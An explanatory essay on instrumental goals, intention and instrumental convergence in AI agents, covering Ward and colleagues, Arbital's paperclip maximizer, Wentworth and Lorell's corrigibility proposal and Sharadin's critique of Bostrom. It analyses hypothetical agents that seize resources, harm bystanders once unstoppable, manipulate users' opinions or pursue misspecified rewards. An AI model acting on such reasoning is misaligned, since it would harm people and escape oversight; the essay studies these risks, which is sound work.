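Another problem arises when an outcome happens partly by luck. In Ward and colleagues' example, a spy signals to enemy submarines to send them into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. Sometimes the signal does not get through, and a submarine heads in a random direction. If it then enters the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

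The final definition therefore concerns outcomes in particular *settings*. A setting is one complete way for the background variables to turn out, such as "the road is clear, the store has milk and a delivery would fail". The guarantee applies only in a chosen set of settings, and that set must also be as small as possible. In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes of the variables Y in the settings W if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

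E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U_{Y_π|W}]

and no smaller Y or W will do. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when, in the settings W, the variables Y take the values they would have had under π.

The small sets leave out days on which the shopper reaches the store and finds no milk. Being at the store gains nothing on those days, so they can drop out of W without making staying home any worse than driving. By the formal definition, the shopper therefore does not intentionally cause the arrival on those days, though most people would say the shopper meant to be there. This also fits poorly with a requirement that Ward and colleagues take from the legal scholar Hal Ashton and believe they meet, that intent should not depend on success. To find out whether being at the store is instrumental, an analyst can avoid this difficulty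 by checking whether it passes in at least one setting.

#### The flaw in an earlier definition

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed an earlier definition of intention in 2018. As Ward and colleagues describe it, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if three conditions hold: the agent intends to influence the variable concerned, the outcome is possible under its policy, and the outcome is the best one possible under that policy. None of these conditions requires that the agent can influence the outcome in the setting where it occurs.

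Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem using a recommendation algorithm that tries to maximize the time a user spends watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest possible score, but the algorithm can't cause this. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it still intends the user to "watch" while asleep, because that is the best outcome. It does not intend the user to watch while awake, even though that is why it chose the content. Under the guarantee test, the algorithm intends the user to watch while awake but not while asleep. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in the agent's own model its decision was an actual cause of that outcome.

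### How far the two tests agree

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome of a variable, the diagram has a directed path from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's utility. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, there are functions and probabilities under which the agent intends to cause an outcome of that variable. Ward and colleagues take this to show that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals.

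The theorem connects the two tests at the level of diagrams. Any event that is off every path fails both. An event on a path can pass one test and fail the other, depending on the numbers assigned to the diagram. For example, there is an incentive on the delivery's arrival even when the shopper drives, but the shopper does not intend a delivery, because driving does not cause one.

The disagreement is more troubling when a guard checks receipts at the exit. Taking the receipt away from a shopper who drives would lower expected utility from 0.855 to 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the receipt. But guaranteeing a receipt to a shopper who stays home would achieve nothing. Guaranteeing a purchase as well would make staying home worth 0.855, but a purchase produces its own receipt, so guaranteeing the purchase alone would be enough, and the smallest set that passes the test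 leaves the receipt out. The shopper therefore does not intend to get the receipt, although it is a necessary step toward the milk.

This happens because the shopper has no option to buy the milk and refuse the receipt. Such an option would be worth 0 with the guard at the door and 0.855 if a receipt turned up anyway, so the receipt would pass the test. The guarantee test therefore reliably finds a necessary step only if the agent could have skipped that step while keeping the others. Ward and colleagues' coffee robot can do this, since it can leave out any step that would happen without its help. In other cases, the analyst has to add such an option to the set of alternatives or rely on the control incentive.

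Explaining why an agent acted as it did requires the guarantee test. The control incentive is the better starting point for studying instrumental pressure, because it can also identify events that the chosen plan does not include.

### Side effects

Burning fuel is a side effect of the shopper's trip, and destroying the car is a side effect of Bob's fire. Both events are certain, and both agents expect them, but neither contributes to the agent's reason for acting. Lawyers sometimes use a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. In Ashton's example, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the plane. The passengers' deaths may play no part in the bomber's reasons, but they are still foreseeable. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave indirect intent out of their definition.

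For the same reason, an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still change it. Carey and colleagues discuss an algorithm that chooses social media posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the algorithm has an incentive to influence those opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the reward, but the posts can still change them as a side effect.

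If another variable is a proxy for the user's opinions, meaning that it rises and falls with them, an incentive on that variable may lead to the same posts as an incentive on the opinions would. Predicted clicks would be such a proxy if the prediction included the effect of earlier posts on those opinions. The absence of a path is therefore weak evidence about behaviour unless the analyst has also looked for proxies.

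### Parts of an end

Someone who sings the first verse of a song in order to sing the whole song does one thing for the sake of another. But the verse is part of the song, so it does not cause the song. The arrows in a causal diagram are supposed to connect separate events, and no intervention can make a singer perform the whole song without the first verse.

One way to keep the diagram coherent is to leave out a node for the song. The utility node then depends directly on the two verses, and is 1 if the audience hears both and 0 otherwise. There is an instrumental control incentive on the first verse, because removing it lowers the utility to 0. The first verse also passes the guarantee test, because if a recording were going to supply it, singing only the second would be just as good. So neither test can distinguish a part of the goal from a cause of it.

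The guarantee test fails if the goal is to sing the whole song oneself. A recording would not help, so the test would have to guarantee that the singer sings the first verse. But the alternative action is to skip that verse, which means the guarantee contradicts the action it is supposed to improve.

The formal tests do not settle whether the verse is instrumental. It resembles an instrumental event because a singer who cares only about completing the song has no reason to begin if she expects a fire alarm after the first verse. But unlike the shopper, who can have the same milk delivered when the car breaks down, the singer cannot complete the same song without its first verse. An analyst who wants to predict what an agent will do when something blocks its usual plan should therefore count the verse as part of the terminal goal. If the singer also enjoys each verse separately, the utility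 function should score the verses separately, which makes the first verse a terminal goal in its own right.

### Symptoms and evidential agents

When no guard checks receipts, the receipt is a *symptom*, meaning that it accompanies the milk but does not help produce it. Both tests work by intervention, so they exclude symptoms.

An evidential decision theorist would score the receipt differently. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the score of an event reflects how good it would be to learn that the event had happened. The score uses P(O | A), the ordinary conditional probability of an outcome O given the news of A. For a shopper who has chosen to drive, news of a receipt makes milk certain and news that there is no receipt rules it out, so the receipt scores 1 and its absence scores 0. A causal decision theorist instead uses the probability of the outcome if someone brought A about. Making a receipt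 appear or disappear would leave the chance of milk at 0.855, so a causal decision theorist would give the receipt and its absence the same score.

An evidential shopper still would not forge receipts, because a receipt that the shopper knows was printed at home is no evidence of a purchase. The two theories also agree on what to do about the milk. Nothing in the shopping model influences the choice, so the choice is evidence only of its own effects. The news "I drive" and the act of driving both give milk a probability of 0.855.

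The theories can recommend different actions when an action is a symptom. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. Suppose that 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers have the gene, and that everyone who has it, and no one else, gets cancer. Someone who learns only that they will not smoke should put their chance of cancer at 0.2, or 0.8 if they learn only that they will. If they care much more about cancer than about the pleasure of smoking, not smoking has the higher evidential score. But giving up smoking does not remove the gene, so a causal theorist who enjoys smoking sees no reason to stop.

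Evidential theorists can reply that the gene must work through something like an urge to smoke. A person who has already noticed the urge learns nothing more about the gene from choosing to smoke, so the choice is no longer bad news. This reply works only if the person can notice whatever connects the gene to the choice.

Both tests are reliable guides to an agent's reasons only if the agent evaluates actions by their effects. An evidential agent that wants to avoid cancer will choose not to smoke for the sake of that goal, even though not smoking does nothing to bring it about. The diagram has arrows from the gene to both the choice and the cancer, but no path from the choice to the cancer, so both tests would count not smoking as irrelevant to avoiding cancer. The expected-utility formula in Yudkowsky's essay does not specify which kind of agent it describes, because P(O | A) can be read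 causally or evidentially.

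## Stating the conditions under which a subgoal serves its goal

Both tests treat "in the car" as one event that either happens or does not. But a person can get into a car in many ways, and some of them ruin the trip. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who gets in by tearing off the car door with a steam shovel, and who may then be unable to drive the car. The shopper wants to be in the car only in a way that still leads to the milk, so anyone who predicts the shopper's behaviour from "in the car" alone will sometimes be wrong.

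### A planning shortcut and where it fails

People use the shorter phrase because it usually works. Almost all ordinary ways of getting into the car are equally good for reaching the store, so a planner can work out once that being in the car is useful, then look for a way in without recalculating the whole trip for each method. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes instrumental value as a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details. When a particular method breaks the usual connection between being in the car and reaching the store, the planner should discard the stored value and calculate the expected utility of that method.

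In the shopping model, a shopper who opens the car door with the key has a 0.855 chance of getting milk. Suppose tearing the door off with a steam shovel lowers this to 0.1. A shopper who had stored the value 0.855 for being in the car would rate the two methods equally, and might pick the steam shovel because it was closer than the keys.

Yudkowsky warns that in abstract philosophy, people also forget that someone who wants B for the sake of C stops wanting it when C is out of reach, though they almost never forget this in daily life. For example, people don't spend the day opening car doors for fear of being stuck outside the car.

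The essay does not explain how a planner can tell that a shortcut is about to fail. Checking every method against the final goal would be safe, but it would require the effort that the shortcut was meant to save.

### The bare subgoal and the narrower one

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* has a notation for the missing conditions. A paperclip maximizer has a utility function U₀ that counts paperclips (strictly, paperclip-seconds, so a clip that lasts longer counts for more). One of its subgoals is to control matter, which has two versions:

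- W₁′ is the bare subgoal, "get matter under my control", whether or not the matter can become paperclips.
- W₁ is the part of W₁′ in which the maximizer can still make paperclips from the matter.

In symbols, W₁ ⊂ W₁′, and E[U₀ | W₁], the expected number of paperclips if a state in W₁ occurs, is high. A maximizer that sealed all its iron in a vault that nothing could open would achieve W₁′ but not W₁.

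A subgoal can have a high average value even if some of the states it covers ruin the plan. Suppose "in the car" covers 100 equally likely states, 99 of them reached with the key and worth 0.855 each, and one reached with the steam shovel and worth nothing. The average is about 0.846, only slightly below 0.855. The risk of ending up in the steam shovel state is small if the state is reached at random, but large if the agent searches the set for the quickest way in and the steam shovel happens to be quickest. When the agent searches this way, every state it might select has to serve the goal.

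Each subgoal has its own subgoals, and the same conditions apply to them. Arbital's maximizer explores the universe to find matter (W₂) and builds interstellar probes to do so (W₃). Further down the chain, it gathers the materials for one probe in one place (W₁₀), lays the next 20 sets of rails for a cart of titanium (W₂₀) and moves a controller upward (W₂₅). Every step has to avoid interfering with the steps above it. The single chain is a simplification, since a real plan would have several subgoals at each level, some of them alternatives.

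An agent that thought about paperclips before each movement of the controller would get little done. According to Arbital, an efficient planner avoids this by using real independences in the world. The best way to lay rails hardly depends on what the titanium is for, so the planner can ignore the distant goal as long as it considers only ordinary ways of laying rails. If its options include building an independent superintelligence whose only goal is to lay rails, it has to check the distant consequences, because such a machine would never stop to let anyone make paperclips. This partly answers the question that Yudkowsky's essay left open. How much the planner needs to check depends on how wide a range of options it is searching, and most small choices come from a narrow range.

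### Whether the conditions make an agent less capable

This account was developed on Arbital to answer an objection to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any terminal goal. The objection is that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be much better at getting them than one that wants them to make paperclips. The competent agents we meet would then all want resources for their own sake, and highly capable paperclip maximizers would not exist.

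The reply is that any competent agent already has to fit large and small steps together so that they don't interfere with each other. Otherwise it couldn't play Go, build a factory or cross a room. A resource hoarder also has to build probes that don't wreck its factories. Nearly all the thinking goes into working out how to build a probe at all, which the hoarder and the paperclip maximizer both have to do. Adding "and then make paperclips" to the end of the chain should take little extra thought.

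Chess provides some support. The best chess engines look for the move that makes winning most likely, given the moves that will probably follow. Programmers could instead have built them out of competing parts, one that protects the queen whatever the consequences and another that fights for the centre. Arbital concedes that some consequences are too subtle for an agent to compute, but a human can see the difference between usable and unusable matter, so a superintelligence should see it too.

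Arbital also considers a goal that would take more computation to check. An AI that wanted people to flourish might have to make sure that none of its own computations were sentient, which could add, say, 5 percent to the computation it needs. It would still choose to do this, because a subagent that needed less computation but hoarded resources and never gave them back would be useless to it.

This shows what an agent with a given goal would build, but the objection was about which agents succeed, and a small disadvantage may matter there. Suppose, for illustration, that a hoarder and its rival start with equal resources, and the rival takes 5 percent longer to double them each time. When the rival has doubled its resources 20 times, the hoarder will have done so 21 times and will own twice as much. The rival could avoid most of this delay by behaving like a hoarder early on and pursuing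 its own goal later. This is easy for a paperclip maximizer, which can turn its iron into paperclips at any time, but harder for an agent that cares how it treats others along the way. The tractability argument is therefore more convincing for paperclips than for goals that restrict the intermediate steps.

### Why the agent needs no separate drive

An agent with a separate drive toward a subgoal would pursue the bare version, W₁′. If airplane passengers had a drive to buy tickets, they would buy them without checking whether they had anywhere to go. Real passengers check both that and the price. In Arbital's example, someone who wants to reach San Francisco could pay $20,000 for a ticket but will prefer one for $400 because it leaves more money for everything else.

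An agent's utility function can score arrivals alone, with no separate term for tickets. The agent will still buy tickets as a result of choosing the best action.

An observer may still mistake the result for a drive. A chess program defends its pawns in most positions but sacrifices one when that is the most likely way to win. Someone who saw only the ordinary positions might conclude that it would not give up a pawn even for checkmate. An observer can tell whether the program values pawns for themselves only from positions in which keeping a pawn conflicts with winning.

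Human curiosity is an exception, a separate drive that Arbital traces to our ancestors' history. For a long time they repeated whatever behaviour had been rewarded, and only later evolved the ability to choose actions by their consequences. An animal that cannot work out that a fact will be useful later can still benefit from enjoying discovery. A paperclip maximizer would estimate how many extra paperclips each fact was likely to bring, and would ignore facts unlikely to bring any. Arbital allows that some ways of developing AI might also produce separate drives.

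A reward function scores an AI's behaviour, and people might accidentally create one that mixes what they want for itself with what they believe leads to it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which even a slight mixture causes severe misalignment, because an agent that optimizes the mixed reward does poorly by the true one. They also discuss how a common method of learning rewards from people can produce the mixture.

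The shopping model suggests one way a small error could have a large effect. Suppose taking milk home is worth 1 and someone adds 0.01 for each minute at the store. Each extra minute raises the total without preventing the shopper from taking the milk home later, so a shopper who could stay indefinitely would never take it home.

### Wentworth and Lorell's case that subgoals are friendlier

An agent that pursues its subgoals only in ways that leave its other plans intact will take some care of its surroundings. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) bases a proposal for safer AI on this observation.

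They start with a person whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the cupboard has no cocoa powder, so the baker has to go out and get some. If the oven melts during that errand, or the baker breaks the eggs in the rush to leave, there will be no cake. Unlike the goal of baking the cake, the goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with *implicit constraints* against making the baker's other subgoals much harder.

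In their second example, a chef cares only about the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a cake. The cake is now a subgoal. Because the chef does not know what customers will order tomorrow, it makes sense to avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that likely dishes might need. There are also other chefs, so whoever uses the eggs should put the rest back where the others will look, or tell them where they are. Nearly every dish needs clean plates and counter space, so the chef has a reason to leave these free for the others, while someone who cared only about this cake might take them all.

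Wentworth and Lorell compare this behaviour to *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down and does not work against them. They reason that if the same few resources are useful for most goals anywhere, an agent that avoided interfering with those resources would rarely get in anyone's way, whatever its own goal was. They propose research into whether designers could leave out the terminal goal and build a mind whose top-level goals have the same constraints as subgoals. The first task they list is working out the exact form of those constraints. According to a related post, *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, the idea depends on people usually being able to solve one part of a plan without changing much of the rest.

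### Whom the constraints protect

The argument's weak point is its restaurant example, in which the chefs treat each other well because they all want the restaurant to succeed. An early commenter on the post observed that two agents who know they share a goal will coordinate anyway, so the example does not need the idea of a subgoal. Wentworth and Lorell concede that a chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city.

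Suppose the shopper on the shopping trip can save time by driving across a neighbour's flowerbed, which raises the chance of reaching the store from 0.95 to 0.96. The expected utility of driving rises from 0.855 to 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864. The implicit constraints protect the car, the keys and the money because the shopper needs them to get milk. The shopper doesn't need the flowers, so the constraints don't protect them, and a shopper who cares only about milk drives across the flowerbed.

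Suppose the neighbour might come out and block the car. If the chance of this is more than about 1 percent (0.009 / 0.864), the shopper does better by going around the flowers. So the flowers are safe only while the neighbour can affect the milk supply. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post likewise argued that other people's goals no longer constrain a powerful AI once it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody can stop it.

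The protection can also end as the plan advances. The baker needs the oven only until the cake is done. Uncertainty about future orders makes the chef careful for longer, but only with things that a future dish might need. Another participant in the discussion remarked that the chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

A subgoal can obstruct even people who share the goal it serves. A head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation leaves the other chefs unable to cook or earn anything in the meantime, and may do so precisely because the restaurant will be more successful afterwards. The same thread contains this counterexample and the observation that the argument fails for warfare and law enforcement, where one side succeeds by frustrating the other.

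Removing the terminal goal is supposed to overcome these limits, since the agent would then respect whatever is useful for most goals and not just for its own. One critic predicted that such an agent would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for nearly everything. A defender of the proposal answered that the agent would adopt the constraints of other goals, which would forbid covering the Earth with robots if that would interfere with most other plans. The critic found this clearer but still expected any such constraints to be "brittle or crippling", meaning either loose enough for a clever agent to get around or so tight that it could hardly act. An agent with a terminal goal can avoid this dilemma by checking each doubtful action against that goal, which this agent cannot do because it has no terminal goal.

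It is also unclear what an agent with no terminal goal would do with its time. Another commenter drew each goal as a point with an arrow to the goal it serves, and noticed that without a terminal goal the diagram must contain a loop, where the agent wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A.

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, groups the proposal with attempts to make an AI minimize its impact, and argues that these cannot distinguish good advice from manipulation. Advice and manipulation both change what a person is trying to do, sometimes drastically, and so can a plain fact. An agent that avoided disturbing people's plans might therefore withhold information they would want.

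Wentworth and Lorell are right that subgoals have constraints, and their examples explain them well. But the constraints follow from the top goal, so they protect other people only as far as those people are useful or dangerous to that goal. The proposal to extend them to everyone still lacks a worked-out mechanism.

### A checklist for writing down a subgoal

An analyst who lists an agent's subgoals should record three conditions for each. In the shopping model they might look like this, with the guard at the exit included:

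| Subgoal | What it must not damage | When it is finished | When to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the car | The car, the keys, the money for the milk | The shopper is ready to drive | Delivery becomes the better plan |
| Be at the store | The car, which the shopper needs for the trip home | The shopper has paid | The store sells out |
| Buy milk | The carton, the car | The shopper has one carton | Milk turns up at home |
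| Keep the receipt | The milk | The shopper has passed the guard | The guard goes home |

The analyst fills in the second column by checking the later steps of the plan and then the agent's other terminal goals. If the neighbour's flowers appear in neither, they do not belong in the column, however much the analyst cares about them. Each entry also has its own time limit. "Be at the store" is finished when the shopper pays, but the car has to keep working until the milk is home.

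The third column depends on what the utility function scores. This shopper gets a utility of 1 for having milk and nothing more for a second carton, so one carton is enough. A paperclip maximizer can always use more matter, so its subgoal of acquiring matter may never be complete.

The pressure toward a subgoal can persist after an agent drops it. A shopper who switches to delivery will drive to the store after all if the delivery company cancels. But a shopper who sets out for a store they know has sold out is either treating the trip as an end in itself or has lost track of its purpose. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models make this mistake.

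## Calculating the pressure toward an event

A shopper who has switched to delivery would still gain something from being at the store. LessWrong's entry on instrumental pressure shows how to put a number on such a gain, but only in a single worked example. A paperclip maximizer assigns 1 unit of utility to each paperclip. It can take a human apart and, with certainty, make 1,000 paperclips from the atoms, but its utility function subtracts 1,000,000 for killing a human:

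1,000 × 1 − 1,000,000 = −999,000

If leaving the human alone is worth 0, the maximizer does that. But the 1,000 units from the paperclips still count, raising the score for taking the human apart from −1,000,000 to −999,000. LessWrong's entry describes this increase as a "bump" in expected utility. Any plan that includes turning the human into paperclips receives the same bump, whether or not the agent chooses that plan.

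The bump could affect what the maximizer does. Given two plans that kill the same person, it would pick the one that uses the person's atoms over the one that wastes them, since −999,000 is better than −1,000,000. It would also gain from a method that made paperclips without killing anyone, even at the lower yield of 900 that the entry imagines.

Each gain or loss is multiplied by its probability. If the process was certain to kill the human but produced the paperclips only 80 percent of the time, the expected gain would be 800 and the total −999,200.

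### Three possible formulas

According to the entry, a sharper definition needs a utility function and a causal model, but the entry doesn't specify which two numbers to subtract in a new case. At least three reconstructed formulas are plausible, though neither the formulas nor their names come from the entry.

- The *net difference* is the agent's expected utility given that the event happens, minus its expected utility given that the event does not happen.
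- The *replanning difference* is the best expected utility the agent can attain if something makes the event happen, minus the best it can attain if something prevents the event.
- The *goal gain* is the amount by which the event raises the part of the utility function that scores the goal. It ignores every other part.

In the paperclip case, the net difference is −999,000 − 0 = −999,000. The replanning difference is the same, because a maximizer that must kill this human and turn them into paperclips scores at most −999,000, while one that cannot do so scores 0. Only the goal gain is 1,000, because it ignores the penalty.

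The goal gain is therefore the only formula that fits the entry's claim that the maximizer remains under pressure to use the human's atoms despite the penalty. By the other two, the maximizer would be under enormous pressure to leave the human alone. Those two formulas are useful for the separate task of predicting what the maximizer will do.

Statisticians already use a quantity much like the goal gain, called the "natural indirect effect". It is the part of a cause's effect that passes through one chosen variable, and Carey and colleagues note that their control incentive amounts to a nonzero effect of this kind. The maximizer's decision affects its utility through the number of paperclips and through the human's death. If the human is left alone, utility is 0. Raising only the number of paperclips to what it would be after disassembly increases utility to 1,000, while changing only whether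 the human dies lowers it to −1,000,000. The two effects add up to the net figure of −999,000.

They add up because this utility function is a sum. A different maximizer might give paperclips no value once it has killed someone. Extra paperclips would still be worth 1,000 to it while the human is alive, but between two plans that kill, the one that uses the atoms would score no better than the one that wastes them. The indirect effect would be 1,000 and the gain from using the atoms in a killing plan would be 0, so an analyst has to say which of the two "pressure" refers to.

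### When something else would do

The net difference and the replanning difference can't be told apart in the paperclip case, but they can in the shopping model. A shopper who gets to the store has a 0.9 chance of getting milk, while one who sets out and finds the road blocked gets none, because they haven't ordered any. The net difference for being at the store is therefore 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

To find the replanning difference, suppose the shopper knows about the blocked road before choosing. The shopper then orders a delivery, which is worth 0.6. Being at the store is worth 0.9, so the difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Without a delivery service, a shopper who can't reach the store gets nothing, and the difference rises to 0.9.

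The 0.9 in these calculations assumes that a shopper who chooses to drive can't also order a delivery. If a friend took the shopper to the store, the shopper could still order a delivery and would have a 0.96 chance of getting milk. The replanning difference would then be 0.36.

| Event | Net difference | Replanning difference | Goal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a human into paperclips, with the penalty | −999,000 | −999,000 | 1,000 |
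| Being at the store, no delivery service | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Being at the store, delivery available | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 compared with staying home, 0.3 compared with ordering a delivery |

The last cell has two numbers because the goal gain specifies which parts of the utility function to count but not which alternative to compare the event with. If the fuel for the trip lowers the shopper's utility by 0.05, counting everything gives 0.85 compared with staying home and 0.25 compared with ordering a delivery. Counting only the milk gives 0.9 and 0.3.

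The choice of comparison is easy to miss in the paperclip example because paperclips add up without limit. A maximizer with enough time can use the atoms of both the human and a nearby boulder, so the human's atoms add 1,000 paperclips whatever else is in the plan. The choice matters for a shopper who wants only one carton of milk, because the store is less important if the milk might come from somewhere else.

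The right comparison depends on the purpose. The figure for how much the shopper would give up to keep the road open is 0.3, because the shopper could still use delivery. If the question is what the store contributes to a plan that relies on it, the figure is 0.9.

A small replanning difference can also be misleading. If delivery were as reliable as being at the store, the shopper would lose nothing by being denied just one of them, so the replanning difference for each would be 0. The shopper would still badly want one of the two. An analyst can avoid this error by also testing the combined event "at the store or using the delivery service", which would be worth 0.9 compared with having neither. Blocking one dangerous step may therefore fail to make an agent safe, since the agent may lose little by taking a different dangerous step.

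If the analyst calculates the net difference from ordinary conditional probabilities, the receipt, which is only a symptom, would score 1, more than being at the store. The analyst therefore has to set each event by intervention, as in the earlier tests.

### More than what?

The gain of 1,000 paperclips in LessWrong's entry rests on an unstated assumption that the human would yield none if not taken apart. If the human works in a paperclip factory and would otherwise make 300 paperclips for the maximizer, the gain falls to 700. If the human would otherwise make 1,200, taking the human apart loses 200 paperclips, and the maximizer has a reason to keep its worker alive even without a penalty.

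The philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends comparativism, the view that instrumental value is always comparative. On this view, a choice has instrumental value to the extent that it leaves the world better than some alternative would have, and the amount varies with the alternative. Nihilists, by contrast, deny that there is any objective fact about what a choice did to help someone achieve their ends, while absolutists think there is such a fact and that it doesn't depend on the alternatives. Gallow argues that comparativism matches how people naturally think about instrumental value and that it supports theories of rational choice that avoid problems in both evidential and causal decision theory.

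Gallow considers how the world actually turns out. On a day when the store has milk, the road is clear and a delivery would have arrived, driving rather than staying home is worth 1, and driving rather than ordering is worth 0. Pressure instead depends on what the agent expects, so it averages over the possible days. On average, driving is worth 0.855 more than staying home and 0.255 more than ordering. An absolutist would need a number for what driving is worth in itself, and the shopping model contains no such number.

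The same difficulty arises in a philosophical dispute about what it means for an action to *promote* a goal. Nathaniel Sharadin examines the dispute in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) because he thinks a well-known argument about dangerous AI depends on it. On the most popular accounts, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable than some baseline. Sharadin describes three baselines and finds a counterexample to each, all involving an academic called Artie.

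One baseline is the probability of reaching the goal by doing nothing, but it misses cases where doing nothing promotes the goal. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it unless he does something gauche, such as asking about his application. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, yet it can't raise the probability of getting the job above the baseline.

Another baseline is the probability of reaching the goal if the agent does not perform the action. Suppose Artie will get the job if he writes to either the chair of the department or the dean, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees him the job but doesn't raise the probability above this baseline, so by this measure it does nothing for his goal. The replanning difference is also zero for a shopper with two perfect ways to get milk.

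The remaining baseline is the probability just before the action. Once he has the job, Artie wants tenure. There is an 88 percent chance that he will publish regularly, a 10 percent chance that he will publish now and then, and a 2 percent chance that he will publish nothing. These give him chances of tenure of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.001. His overall chance is therefore:

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

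If Artie publishes occasionally, his chance of tenure drops from the baseline of 0.911 to 0.75, so publishing occasionally would count as working against tenure. Sharadin finds this absurd, because publishing occasionally is far better than publishing nothing. The baseline is wrong because it includes a forecast of Artie's own diligence.

Sharadin's remedy, developed with Finnur Dellsén, drops the single baseline. Doing one thing *rather than* another promotes a goal if the goal is more probable given the first than given the second. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. When people say that something promotes a goal without naming an alternative, the context usually makes the comparison clear.

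Philosophers also disagree about goals that are certain to be achieved anyway. *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017) defends probabilistic accounts against the charge that they give implausible results in such cases. The probabilistic result suits instrumental pressure, whichever account of reasons is right, because if a delivery were certain to bring the milk, driving to the store would add nothing to the shopper's expected utility.

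### Sharadin's argument about dangerous AI

Sharadin's target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2012 that superintelligent agents with very different final goals would have some of the same instrumental reasons. Sharadin reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
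3. Therefore, almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first step and agrees that the conclusion follows from the two premises. He also agrees that such a reason could be dangerous, since an agent might acquire resources by keeping humans from them. But he rejects the second step, even though it seems obvious because energy is useful for nearly everything and an agent can trade away any surplus. He thinks an intuition about what promotes what is not a good enough reason to build bunkers or hand AI development over to governments.

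On the contrastive account, the second step must include what the agent would otherwise do. Sharadin illustrates the danger of leaving this out with a man called Brett, who, given almost any goal, has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. Omitting the poison makes this reason seem more alarming than it is, since Brett is a threat only if he is likely to face just those two options.

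The argument about AI has two versions when completed in the same way. In one, acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* promotes almost any goal. Sharadin finds this very plausible but not worrying, because an agent will rarely have to choose between extreme resources and none. People could prevent such choices by giving every agent a basic income. He uses this example to criticize the argument, not to propose a safety measure. If a basic income would remove the danger, the argument can't have shown that agents are dangerous in a wide range of situations.

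In the other version, acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal more than acquiring moderate ones does. That would be worrying, but Sharadin considers it false. He is as likely to be able to buy a stick of gum with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would be less likely to achieve that goal with extreme wealth. A defender of Bostrom could reply that most of the goals a superintelligent agent is likely to have require extreme resources. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to believe this, and that the argument was supposed to work without any knowledge of the agent's goals.

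Sharadin then tries a different account of promotion, based on *fit*, in which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If Sia wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain she counts improves the match. This account can handle some goals that nobody can achieve. *Checking the Neighborhood* (Sharadin 2016) gives the example of a desire that none of one's desires is ever satisfied. The probability of satisfying it is always 0, but someone can still get closer by frustrating a few other desires. Extreme resources do not improve the match with a goal unless the goal involves them, so Sharadin finds no support for Bostrom here either.

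Bostrom's own examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi, for which more hardware always seems useful. Sharadin replies that Bostrom needs to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals, and has not. Sharadin also distinguishes having extreme resources from *pursuing* them. Sharadin would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail in worse ways than the pursuit of a moderate amount.

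He concludes that we needn't be scared, "at least not because of arguments concerning instrumental convergence". He agrees that an agent with certain goals could be very dangerous, but he denies that almost any goal would make an agent dangerous, or that these arguments show catastrophe to be the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

### Testing the argument

Sharadin is right that a comparison with having no resources shows very little. An agent that maximizes expected utility will acquire extreme resources only if doing so has higher expected utility than every other option, and acquiring a moderate amount is usually one of those options.

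Sharadin's case against the comparison with moderate resources is weaker, because it relies on the probability of achieving a goal. Some goals can never be fully achieved. Nobody can calculate every decimal of pi, so the probability of doing so is 0 with one computer or a million, and a purely probabilistic account implies that nothing promotes that goal. Sharadin himself raised this objection in 2016, using the example of the desire that no desire be satisfied. A utility function avoids the problem by scoring the number of digits calculated. A contrastive account can then say that having a million computers promotes the goal much more than having one.

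The fit account does not support Sharadin's conclusion either. If we apply it to the shopper as he applies it to resources, getting into the car would not promote having milk, because being in the car does not make the world any more like one with milk at home. By the same reasoning, hardly any ordinary means would promote anything. If we instead count what the car trip leads to, we must also count what resources lead to. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the fit account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, but they must then decide again what to compare.

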